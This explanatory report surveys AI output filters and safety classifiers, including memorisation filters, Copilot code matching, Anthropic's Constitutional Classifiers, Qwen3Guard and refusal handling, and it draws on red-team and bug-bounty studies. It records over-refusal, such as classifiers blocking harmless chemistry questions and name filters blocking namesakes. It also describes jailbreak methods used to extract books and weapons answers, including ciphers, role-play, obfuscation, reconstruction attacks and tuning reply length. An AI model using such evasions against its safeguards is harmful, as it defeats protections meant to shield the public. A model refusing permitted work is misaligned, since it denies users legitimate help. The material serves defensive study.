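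In a second experiment, a simulation, Debenedetti and colleagues gave GPT-Neo a permanent filter whose index included 1,000 private keys (the long random strings people use to log in to servers). They recovered about 90% of the keys, using an average of around 340,000 queries. The model had never seen the keys, so they could only have leaked through the filter.

Debenedetti and colleagues offer no specific remedy for memorisation filters. They ask developers to analyse the privacy of the whole system, including its filters, instead of the model alone. Differentially private training, which adds random noise so that no single document has much influence on the model, does not prevent this leak, because the filter still responds to the exact text of each document. They suggest that a randomly chosen threshold might help with a different kind of filter, which compares a user's query with earlier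 queries, but they did not test it.

Removing keys and passwords from the data before training avoids the problem, since neither the model nor the index then contains them. A developer who cannot find them all must either put a document in the index, where the filter can reveal it, or leave it out, in which case the filter will not block it if the model has memorised it.

### GitHub's filter today

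According to GitHub's current documentation, a search compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. The index excludes private repositories and code from elsewhere, so a match mainly shows that the code is public, which anyone could find out by searching for it. Deleted code may be an exception, because it can stay in the index until the next refresh, and GitHub refreshes the index only every few months.

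The search has to be fast, because programmers expect suggestions as they type. GitHub allows 10 to 20 milliseconds to search an index of billions of files. Copilot users and organisations can block matching suggestions or allow them with a reference to the file and its licence, if GitHub has found one. Allowing them with a reference suits code well, because many open-source licences permit copying on conditions such as naming the original programmer.

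GitHub says its search finds matches for less than 1% of Copilot's suggestions. This figure excludes any near-copies the search misses. Copilot also does not recheck a suggestion after the user edits it.

Blocking is not available in every tool. GitHub's February 2026 notice *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* explains that the coding agent, which works in the background on whole tasks, ignores the block setting. If the agent writes code that matches a public repository, the code stays in and the session log highlights it with a link to the original. A company that chose blocking for legal reasons therefore needs someone to read those logs, and the agent can write a lot of code before anyone does.

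### Whole books from deployed models

Ahmed and colleagues tested how well the protections of commercial chat models prevent users from extracting long copyrighted texts. In August and September 2025, they gave four models the opening words of a book and asked them to continue, then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 first refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's training to refuse. The table shows one run per model with *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

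| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the requests to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The percentages include only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words that appear in the right order, so coincidence cannot explain them and the true shares may be higher. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published after the four models were trained, and none of them could continue it.

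Harry Potter was an extreme case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of Orwell's *1984* and of two out-of-copyright books, but most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Ahmed and colleagues chose mostly books that another model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised, so the results don't show how much of an average book a model could repeat.

Gemini showed the clearest sign of an output filter, sometimes returning an empty reply with a link to Google's documentation on reciting copyrighted material. This happened less often with different settings and wording. Claude refused when replies were longer but not when they were shorter, so the researchers adjusted the reply length for each model and could often ask for hundreds of continuations without being stopped.

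A check applied to each reply separately cannot detect that hundreds of short replies add up to a book. A service could instead keep a running total of the text each user has received from each indexed book, and stop when the total gets too high. But it would have to store a record of what each user has read, and a determined user could get around the limit by spreading requests over several accounts. Ahmed and colleagues did not test such a limit.

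Ahmed and colleagues showed that the protections on these four services did not reliably prevent long copies, but they could not determine how good the filters were. From outside, they could rarely distinguish a refusal by the model from a block by separate software. They also had no access to the providers' indexes or matching rules, and could not see how many copies the filters stop in ordinary use. The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. The researchers told the companies about the problem on 9 September 2025, and three months later the method still worked on some of the systems.

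The models also wrote thousands of words that followed a book's plot and used its characters without copying its sentences. Copyright law can cover this kind of copying too, but an index of word sequences cannot detect it.

Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *CopyShield*, compared three defences that do not need such an index. They trained two small models to memorise five old novels, which stood in for copyrighted books. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with copying measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

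| Defence | Near-exact copying | Effect on other answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.263 | Not applicable |
| Making words less likely if a second model, trained on the novels, also favours them | 0.192 to 0.203 | 0–2% came out garbled or repetitive |
| Further training that rewards refusing to copy | 0.002 | 58% of answers to factual questions got stuck in repetition |
| A classifier that reads the model's internal state before it answers | 0.029 | The model refused 84% of requests to describe events in the novels |

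The first defence leaves most of the copying in place, and the second damages acceptable answers. The second did less damage with the other model, Mistral 7B, where 10–14% of the answers were repetitive. The classifier seems to do best on close paraphrase. Only 1 of 200 answers about the plot was too similar to the book, but that was because the classifier refused most of the requests.

Alshehyari and colleagues regard close paraphrase as an unsolved problem. Their test measures how similar an answer is in meaning to the original passage, and they stress that a high score is only a warning sign and has no legal force. Someone who asks how Jonathan Harker first meets Count Dracula wants to know what happens in the book, so a good answer will resemble the passage to some extent. Developers must decide how much resemblance to allow before they can build a filter for close paraphrase.

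## Trained classifiers that read replies as they are written

No index could list every explanation of how to make a chemical weapon, so a developer who wants to block them can describe them in general terms and train a model to recognise them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two papers on filters of this kind, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. The classifiers' training data comes from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language, and they can stop a reply while Claude is still writing it.

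Anthropic designed these classifiers to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that reliably get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. Someone without scientific training would need many correct answers to make a weapon, and couldn't tell if an answer was wrong.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025) uses a rough calculation to show how much a partial defence could help. Suppose making a weapon takes 50 steps, and a model without safeguards gives a novice a 95% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The researchers assume that with the filters, a novice gets full detail for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the rest. This lowers the average chance per step to 77%, and the chance of completing all 50 to 0.77⁵⁰, or about 2 in a million. They present this only as an illustration, since real steps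 depend on each other and a novice can recover from a mistake by asking more questions.

### From written rules to training examples

The constitution for chemical weapons has a list of forbidden topics, such as producing restricted chemicals, and a longer list of permitted ones, such as school chemistry and the ingredients of cleaning products. The permitted list also includes hacking and forging identity cards, which are harmful but are labelled as acceptable in the training data because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons.

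A version of Claude that was not trained to refuse writes questions on all these topics, then harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any refusals. Software then translates each example, paraphrases it or rewrites it in the style of a known jailbreak. These variants keep the original label, so the classifier learns to treat a forbidden explanation the same way when it is in French. The researchers also add harmless conversations from outside contractors.

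With this method, Anthropic can respond to a new type of attack by editing the rules and generating more examples. However, the quality of the examples limits the quality of the classifier. The researchers tried adding attacks and harmless prompts that a model had invented, but later dropped both because the supposedly harmless prompts were too close to the forbidden topics and made the labels unreliable.

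Examples of permitted topics also help the classifier catch harmful text, and adding them improved its robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. The researchers set the threshold for blocking so that few harmless conversations exceed it. If the classifier gives high scores to harmless chemistry questions, they have to raise the threshold, which lets more harmful text through.

### A score after every token

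The output classifier is a language model with an extra component that produces a score after each token of the reply. The score estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, judging only by the part written so far:

*p*ₖ = P(complete reply is harmful | tokens 1 to *k*).

If any score exceeds the threshold, the service stops the reply. A low score later can't undo this, so the risk of a mistaken stop grows with the length of the reply. Replies in a sample of real Claude traffic averaged about 607 tokens. If each token of a harmless reply had a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, and these chances were independent, the service would stop about 0.6% of harmless replies early.

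A classifier that waits for more context makes fewer mistakes but lets more text through. For example, two replies might both begin, "Mixing these two cleaning products produces a poisonous gas." One then advises opening the windows and leaving the room, while the other explains how to produce more of the gas. Stopping both replies after the first sentence deprives one user of safety advice. If the classifier waits, the other user receives some of the instructions before it has enough evidence to stop the reply.

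The training labels make this harder, because each label applies to a whole reply. If half the training replies with that opening are harmful, the classifier will tend to score the opening at 0.5, although the sentence itself is harmless. The first-generation classifier began its training on individual token scores and gradually switched to the highest score so far:

(1 − ω) *p*ₖ + ω max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₖ),

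where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. The maximum matches how the service uses the scores. One mistaken high score in a harmless reply counts as an error at every later token, so training discourages such scores strongly.

To test whether the classifier stopped replies early enough, the researchers ran 10,000 jailbreak attempts and cut each blocked reply at the token where the score first exceeded the threshold. A grading model then rated the text before the cut as harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts.

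The surrounding software has to act on the classifier's score immediately. During testing, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but a bug was responsible. It delivered up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, which is nearly a hundred words and enough for several steps of a procedure.

### How the first generation performed

Anthropic tested a prototype with HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 took an active part over two months. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on this (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

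An automatic grader compared each answer with what a model without safeguards would have written. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half as much detail. When the researchers required equal detail, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and the best participant got answers to six across several reports. The more successful participants mostly exploited the grader. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got answers so long that they happened to contain many of the details on the grader's list.

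The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial service. The test shows that classifiers can resist months of attacks if their developers accept a very high rate of false positives.

The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks. Anthropic's announcement reports that 86% of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers, compared with 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), an increase too small to be statistically significant. They also raised computing costs by 23.7%.

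These results come from a pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies. A smaller comparison, using prompts from the HackerOne programme and a different set of rules, helps separate their effects. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude with only its ordinary training, 2% with a prompt classifier added and 0.5% with both. The starting figure is low partly because of the questions that participants had reworded. The prompt classifier probably accounted for most of the added computation, because prompts in the sample of real traffic averaged 19,323 tokens and made up 97% of the text the two classifiers processed.

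The rise in refusals was small overall but larger for chemists. The classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Among 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from real chatbot users, they blocked 3.4% that Claude would otherwise have answered. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so the researchers blame the classifier's limited knowledge of chemistry more than the method.

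In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

The most successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones. The demonstration helped attackers by immediately grading the answers they obtained, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a real service it could have updated them or investigated users who kept triggering them.

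### Judging the reply together with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which followed in January 2026, reports two weaknesses in the first design. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a harmful request into parts that look harmless separately, often within a much longer text, and the model puts them back together. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its reply. Some disguises, such as Base64, are recognisable from the reply alone, but others depend on the prompt, which may have given ordinary words a secret meaning, so the reply reads like a riddle or a recipe.

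The new design has an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then reassesses the prompt and reply together as the model writes. If the prompt has redefined a word, the classifier can use that definition when the word appears in the reply. Reconstruction attacks also become easier to spot once the reply begins, because the model often reassembles the parts in a way that looks like a cipher. The first-generation prompt classifier already blocked attempts to set up a cipher, whatever the topic. This rule avoids the need to decode every possible disguise, but it also blocks users who want to play a harmless code game.

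Disguises can make a model less capable. Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the hardest part of GPQA from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. A weapon-maker using them would get many wrong answers, but developers can't count on this. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who had access to substantial jailbreaks from government testers in Britain and the United States, reach the opposite conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*.

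The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers, because a larger model now had to process the replies as well as the prompts. Anthropic reduced this with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computation. Many false positives from the first classifier are acceptable because its flags don't block anything by themselves.

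In the first cascade, the initial classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. The average exchange therefore took 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second classifier alone, and the initial classifier accounted for 77% of that. To save much more, Anthropic needed a first check that used almost no compute.

### A probe on the model's own activations

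As a language model processes each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, that it uses to choose the next token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, then adds up the results and a constant:

*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*.

Here *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, and training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*. The result *z*ₜ is a logit, a score that can be any real number. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts it to a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 50%.

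The probe needs little extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. In the researchers' example, which uses Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A single token can produce a high score by chance, so during training the researchers average the logits over 16 tokens. Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 5. The logit of 5 alone corresponds to a 99% probability of harm, but the average, (15 × −4 + 5)/16 ≈ −3.4, corresponds to about 3%. In the running service, the probe instead uses a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

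The researchers also found a better way to train on replies with harmless openings. They weight the error at each token by

*w*ₜ = e^(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σ e^(*z̄*ₛ/τ),

where *z̄*ₜ is the averaged logit, the sum covers all the tokens *s* in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1 and only two positions, scoring −4 and 3, the second gets 99.9% of the weight. In a harmful reply, the probe can therefore give the harmless sentence about cleaning products a low score with almost no penalty, provided that it gives the instructions a high one. In a harmless reply, nearly all the weight falls on the most suspicious token, which penalises false alarms heavily.

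In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, so the final system combines them. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the software runs the larger classifier and calculates

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

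For example, if the probe gives 2 and the larger classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a 44% probability of harm. If the larger classifier gives 1 instead, the final score is 1.55, or 82%. One classifier can decide an escalated case only if its score outweighs the other's.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, so its decisions did not affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, or 500 in a million. Because the probe uses negligible compute, the system needs only about one-eighteenth of the compute required to run the larger classifier on every exchange.

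This calculation assumes the escalated exchanges are of average length. The researchers report a saving of about 40 times over their first exchange classifier, partly because they also made the larger classifier more efficient. The refusal rate does not measure how many of the 500 refusals would be correct. Many could be false positives, since few people ask about making weapons.

### What the comparison between versions can support

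Anthropic ran another reward programme for each version, now with eight questions. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table gives costs relative to the older pair of classifiers.

| Version | Relative cost | Real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts |
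|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 |

The reduction in compute is large and easy to explain. The evidence for fewer refusals is weaker. The paper compares the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but Anthropic's later version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

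The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the newer versions. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities. If they occurred independently, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer versions together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, while the old rate would have produced about 19. This is better evidence that exchange classifiers help, but Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions, so the classifiers may not explain the whole difference.

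The systems rank differently by working time. The only serious vulnerability in the final version took 30 hours to find, by the participant's own estimate. The average was 33 hours for the first cascade and longer for the single exchange classifier. The researchers emphasise the shortest time to any discovery, on which the final version does best.

Rates per attempt and per hour also depend on who is attacking. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the first cascade that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and considerable effort. A person may need weeks to make 198,000 attempts, but a program can make them much faster if the service doesn't limit how often it can try.

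All these tests concern weapons of mass destruction, where a company can write fairly precise rules and users rarely need the forbidden details. They don't show how well the same method would work for harassment or self-harm, where people disagree more about what a model should say.

### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but government testers have also examined its classifiers. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested several versions on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses, and Anthropic changed the system's design in response.

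In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. UK AISI believes this is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers, and warns that defences that check one interaction at a time will struggle to stop it. An exchange classifier checks more than the reply, but still only one conversation. Anthropic's idea of investigating users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers would add information that no single exchange contains.

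UK AISI has also tested other companies' safeguards. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable report finds* (2025) reports that the institute's testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, up from minutes, but still found a way past every system they tested. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

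The research organisation FAR.AI compared four deployed models under identical conditions in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but did break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimated costs differed by more than a hundredfold.

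This is good evidence that some companies protect their models far better than others. It doesn't show how much of the difference comes from output classifiers, because an attacker also has to overcome the model's own training and any checks on the prompt. FAR.AI also had some familiarity with Anthropic's system already, since *Constitutional Classifiers++* thanks it for testing earlier versions.

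### An open streaming classifier

Developers without a large company's resources can download a streaming classifier. The Qwen Team, which makes Alibaba's open language models, released one with its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Stream Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and supports 119 languages and dialects.

| | Anthropic's final system | Stream Qwen3Guard |
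|---|---|---|
| Harms covered in the tests | Weapons of mass destruction | Eight broad categories, including violence, self-harm, personal data and copyright |
| What it examines | The guarded model's activations, then the exchange itself | The text of the conversation |
| Training labels | One for each exchange | One for each token |
| Protection against a stray high score | Averaging over tokens | Two flagged tokens in a row |
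| Availability | Not public | Free to download and use |

The Qwen Team needed to label the exact token at which each training reply became harmful. It cut each reply after every token and had several language models continue it. If a full-reply version of Qwen3Guard judged at least 85% of the continuations unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate for the boundary. A larger model then judged the text up to that point without guessing what would follow. The first token that failed both tests marked the boundary, and everything after it received the harmful label.

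The second test helps prevent harmless openings, like that of the reply about cleaning products, from being labelled harmful. Many continuations of such an opening may be harmful, particularly if the models writing them have weak safeguards, but the larger model judges only the words already written. The Qwen Team therefore accounts for harmless openings when labelling the data, while Anthropic does so when weighting errors.

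Classifiers that judge partial replies are somewhat less accurate. The Qwen Team measures performance by F1, which combines precision and recall into a score out of 100. On English replies, the 8-billion-parameter version that reads complete replies averaged 83.9, and the streaming version of the same size averaged 81.1. The smaller 4-billion-parameter streaming version scored slightly higher, at 81.8.

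In return, the streaming version processes each token only once. Rerunning the full-reply version after every 32 tokens of a 640-token reply would mean processing 32 + 64 + … + 640 = 6,720 tokens, over ten times as many.

To measure delay, human annotators marked the first harmful sentence in each of 813 replies. The streaming classifier's first flag fell in that sentence in about 86% of the replies. The classifier did worse when a reply included the model's reasoning, which tends to be long and untidy. In about 67% of 569 such cases, it detected the harmful content within the first 128 tokens. A service that shows users the reasoning as it appears would show some harmful text before the classifier flags it.

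The F1 scores can't be compared with Anthropic's attack success rates because they come from fixed collections of examples, not from people trying to defeat the classifier. The collections also follow different rules about what is harmful. The same 8-billion-parameter streaming classifier scored at most 88.9 on one English collection and 64.6 on another. To accommodate these different rules, Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, which each developer can choose to block or allow. Its reported averages use whichever choice scored better on each collection, so a developer who must use one setting for all traffic should expect somewhat lower scores.

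Other streaming classifiers include SCM and Kelp, which *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares with Qwen3Guard and its own method. The paper counts a reply as unsafe if a classifier flags it at any point. SCM typically works from the guarded model's internal activations, as Anthropic's probe does. Developers can use this approach only if they have access to those activations, which rules out most models that companies offer solely as an online service.

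Anyone can test an open classifier, and a small company can adapt one to its own rules. An attacker can also download it and try out ways to disguise harmful text, without a reward programme's time limit or a company watching for repeated blocks. Developers who rely on an unmodified open classifier should assume that some attackers have already practised against it.

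## Fixed refusals and warnings

When a filter blocks a reply, the service still has to send the user something. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, tried two early solutions at Facebook AI Research. Their small-talk chatbot sometimes agreed with offensive remarks, so they added a classifier that checked both the user's messages and the bot's. When it flagged a message, the bot sent a fixed reply. One version began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" and thanked the user for talking. The other changed the subject to one of 1,087 safe topics, chosen at random; for example, it suggested talking about Cheetos after a user boasted of stealing from people in a park.

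When people wrote conversations to provoke the bot, human judges accepted 55% of its replies if it had no classifier and 94.4% if it had one trained on conversations of this kind. Adding a second classifier, for politics, religion and other sensitive topics, raised the figure to 96.6%, but the bot then changed the subject in 4.8% of its replies during ordinary chat, up from 0.3%.

Xu and colleagues also trained the model itself to give the fixed replies, so that it could work without a classifier. Judges preferred the apologetic version to the original bot only 40% of the time. They preferred the version that changed the subject 46% of the time, which was not significantly different from the original. Xu and colleagues conclude that bland replies are less engaging, but the evidence is thin. They didn't compare the two versions directly, and in a separate test on ordinary conversations the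 apologetic bot used its fixed line only about 1% of the time.

This research did not cover replies to people who talk about harming themselves. Changing to a random new topic would be a terrible response to such a person, so even a simple service needs more than one fixed message.

### What a developer's program receives

Many developers now reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their own programs send it requests. Such a program has to recognise a refusal before it can show the user a suitable message. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the signals that Claude models return with each reply. Three of them are easy to confuse if a program looks only at the text:

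| Signal | Meaning | What the program should do |
|---|---|---|
| `end_turn` | The model finished | Use the reply |
| `max_tokens` | The reply reached its length limit | Request the rest or mark the reply as incomplete |
| `refusal` | A safety classifier stopped the reply | Discard any partial text and try another model |

With a refusal, the program also receives a short explanation and usually a category. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the categories are hacking, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and other breaches of its usage policy. Anthropic may change the explanation's wording at any time, so it advises developers to display the text but not write code that depends on it.

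The API treats a refusal as a successful request, so a monitoring system that counts only errors will show no problem even if every customer is being refused. The API's refusal signal also covers only blocks by classifiers. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a failed input or copyright check produces an error code, while the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. To count all refusals, a developer has to look for the refusal signal, these error codes, and refusals in the text.

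Other software may use different names. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that the institute's testing software, Inspect, changes Claude's `refusal` to `content_filter`.

If the classifier stops a reply partway, the developer's program has to remove the text already on the screen. It also has to remove or rephrase the blocked exchange in the stored conversation, because Anthropic warns that the model will otherwise keep refusing. Without this step, a customer of the shop whose innocent question triggered the classifier could ask about a parcel and get another refusal. Anthropic recommends that developers write their own message for users, so the shop decides whether the customer sees an apology, a phone number or an unexplained error.

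### Handing the request to another model

Several of Anthropic's 2026 models, including Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, can pass a blocked request to another Claude model, but only if the developer turns this on. The developer can let Anthropic choose the second model by refusal category, or name up to three models to try in order. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the developer's own program has to make the second request.

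Anthropic sets safeguards for each model according to what that model can do, so an older, less capable model may be allowed to answer a question that a newer one has to decline. If the newer model refuses a security engineer's harmless question about malware, the older one can answer it instead. An attacker gains little from this, since anyone with access to the older model could have asked it directly. In some categories, such as attempts to extract private reasoning, Anthropic doesn't recommend trying a second model, and the refusal stands.

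If the reply was streaming when a classifier stopped it, any text already sent stays on the user's screen and the second model continues from it. Otherwise, the API drops the partial text and the second model starts again.

For about an hour afterwards, the API may send requests in the same conversation straight to the second model. This avoids predictable refusals, but one false positive can leave a user with a weaker model for the rest of the conversation. The API reports which model answered, and the developer decides whether to tell the user.

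Automatic switching is recent. In an earlier version of its documentation, Anthropic suggested that developers who often got refusals from Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 change their code to use Sonnet 4. Retrying costs money, partly because the second model has to process the conversation from the beginning. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, describes a credit that removes the extra charge for storing the conversation again after Claude Fable 5 refuses.

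Switching models can also confuse safety testers, who may think Fable 5 gave a dangerous answer when another model wrote it. UK AISI's software records which model wrote each reply.

### The names that ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*, a news report in the AI Incident Database, describes how ChatGPT began an answer, stopped partway, erased the text and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response." The chat then ended, and the user had to open a new one (Cuthbertson, 2024).

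404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the same thing happened if the name appeared anywhere in the user's message. A user who pasted a long document that mentioned a David Mayer would have lost the whole answer. 404 Media got the same error with the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* adds David Faber and Brian Hood.

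OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake. It fixed the error for that name, but the other names still caused it. An OpenAI spokesman told a reporter that the company did not comment on individual cases, according to another report in the AI Incident Database.

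Hood's case suggests one reason for such a filter. In 2023, ChatGPT generated a false claim that a court had found Hood, an Australian mayor, guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers told reporters that he had exposed the bribes, and he considered suing OpenAI for defamation (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI could not easily remove the false story from the model, but a name filter could block responses that repeated it. The filter also blocked responses stating that Hood had exposed the bribes.

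Defamation does not fully explain the list. One reporter tried the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, and ChatGPT wrote it normally. A copyright lawsuit against OpenAI cites work by Zittrain and Turley, but the names of other authors cited there caused no error, according to the report in the AI Incident Database.

OpenAI has not described the tool, but it behaved like a search for exact strings. ZME Science reports that ChatGPT would talk about David de Rothschild, an environmentalist whose full name is David Mayer de Rothschild, but crashed on "David Mayer". Many users assumed de Rothschild had asked OpenAI to remove him. He told the Guardian he had never contacted the company, and blamed conspiracy theories.

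A filter like this also blocks answers about unrelated people, because names are not unique. If 200 people share a name and one of them needs protection, the filter blocks every answer about the other 199, some of whom may be historical figures or authors whose work students need to discuss. If the shop's assistant used the same filter, it could not greet a customer called Brian Hood by name.

A developer could narrow the rule by requiring a second detail near the name, such as a town or an employer. This would spare most namesakes, but it would miss a false claim that leaves out the detail. A more accurate filter would have to identify which person a sentence is about, which a list of strings can't do.

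### The same refusal every time

Developers can test a single fixed refusal once, translate it properly and have a lawyer approve it. Software can recognise it reliably, and it can't contain any of the harmful text that the filter blocked. If every rule triggers the same message, an attacker can't tell from it which rule applied.

Honest users can't find out why a response was blocked either. ChatGPT's error did not indicate whether the program had broken, the name was private or a lawyer had intervened, so people speculated. A chemistry teacher who gets an unexplained refusal doesn't know whether to rephrase the question, complain or give up.

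Even if every refusal uses the same message, users can still tell whether the filter blocked each attempt. If there are 1,000 equally likely guesses about what a consistent filter forbids, ten well-chosen attempts can be enough to find the right one, because ten yes-or-no answers distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. Blocks can reveal private training data in a similar way.

Claude's refusals reveal more than this. Each attempt can end in a refusal with one of five named categories, a refusal with no category, or an ordinary answer. These seven possible outcomes can reveal up to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits per attempt. If the reply stops partway, the stopping point also suggests which passage caused the problem. The same detail helps an honest developer tell customers what kind of question to avoid and choose a suitable second model.

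Anthropic discourages large-scale probing partly by charging for it. It charges the usual price for a request refused before any output if the refusal's category is biological harm, competing AI models or private reasoning. Those are the categories in which Anthropic has measured few false positives, as of September 2026. It does not charge for such refusals in the hacking category, perhaps because security professionals ask many harmless questions that look like attacks. A well-funded attacker can still pay to find a filter's limits.

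### Training the model to give the safe part

OpenAI has tried to reduce outright refusals by changing how it trains its models. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe a weakness in the older method, which taught a model to judge the user's intent and then either answer in full or refuse. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. It answered in full when the question was worded like an engineering exercise, but refused when they asked for the same details more bluntly.

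Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose among three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without usable detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else. It then practises on further prompts, and two grading models score each reply from 0 to 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*). The reward is

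*r* = *h* × *s*.

The reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, as in these invented examples. A complete set of dangerous instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, and might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A general answer with good advice on where to get professional help might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model can get a fair reward even when it has to decline, because the helpfulness score counts good alternatives as well as direct answers.

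Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores can still rank an answer that breaks the policy slightly above a completely safe one. A perfectly helpful answer with a safety score of 0.8 earns 0.8, while a completely safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.7 earns only 0.7. How often this matters depends on how low the safety grader scores borderline answers.

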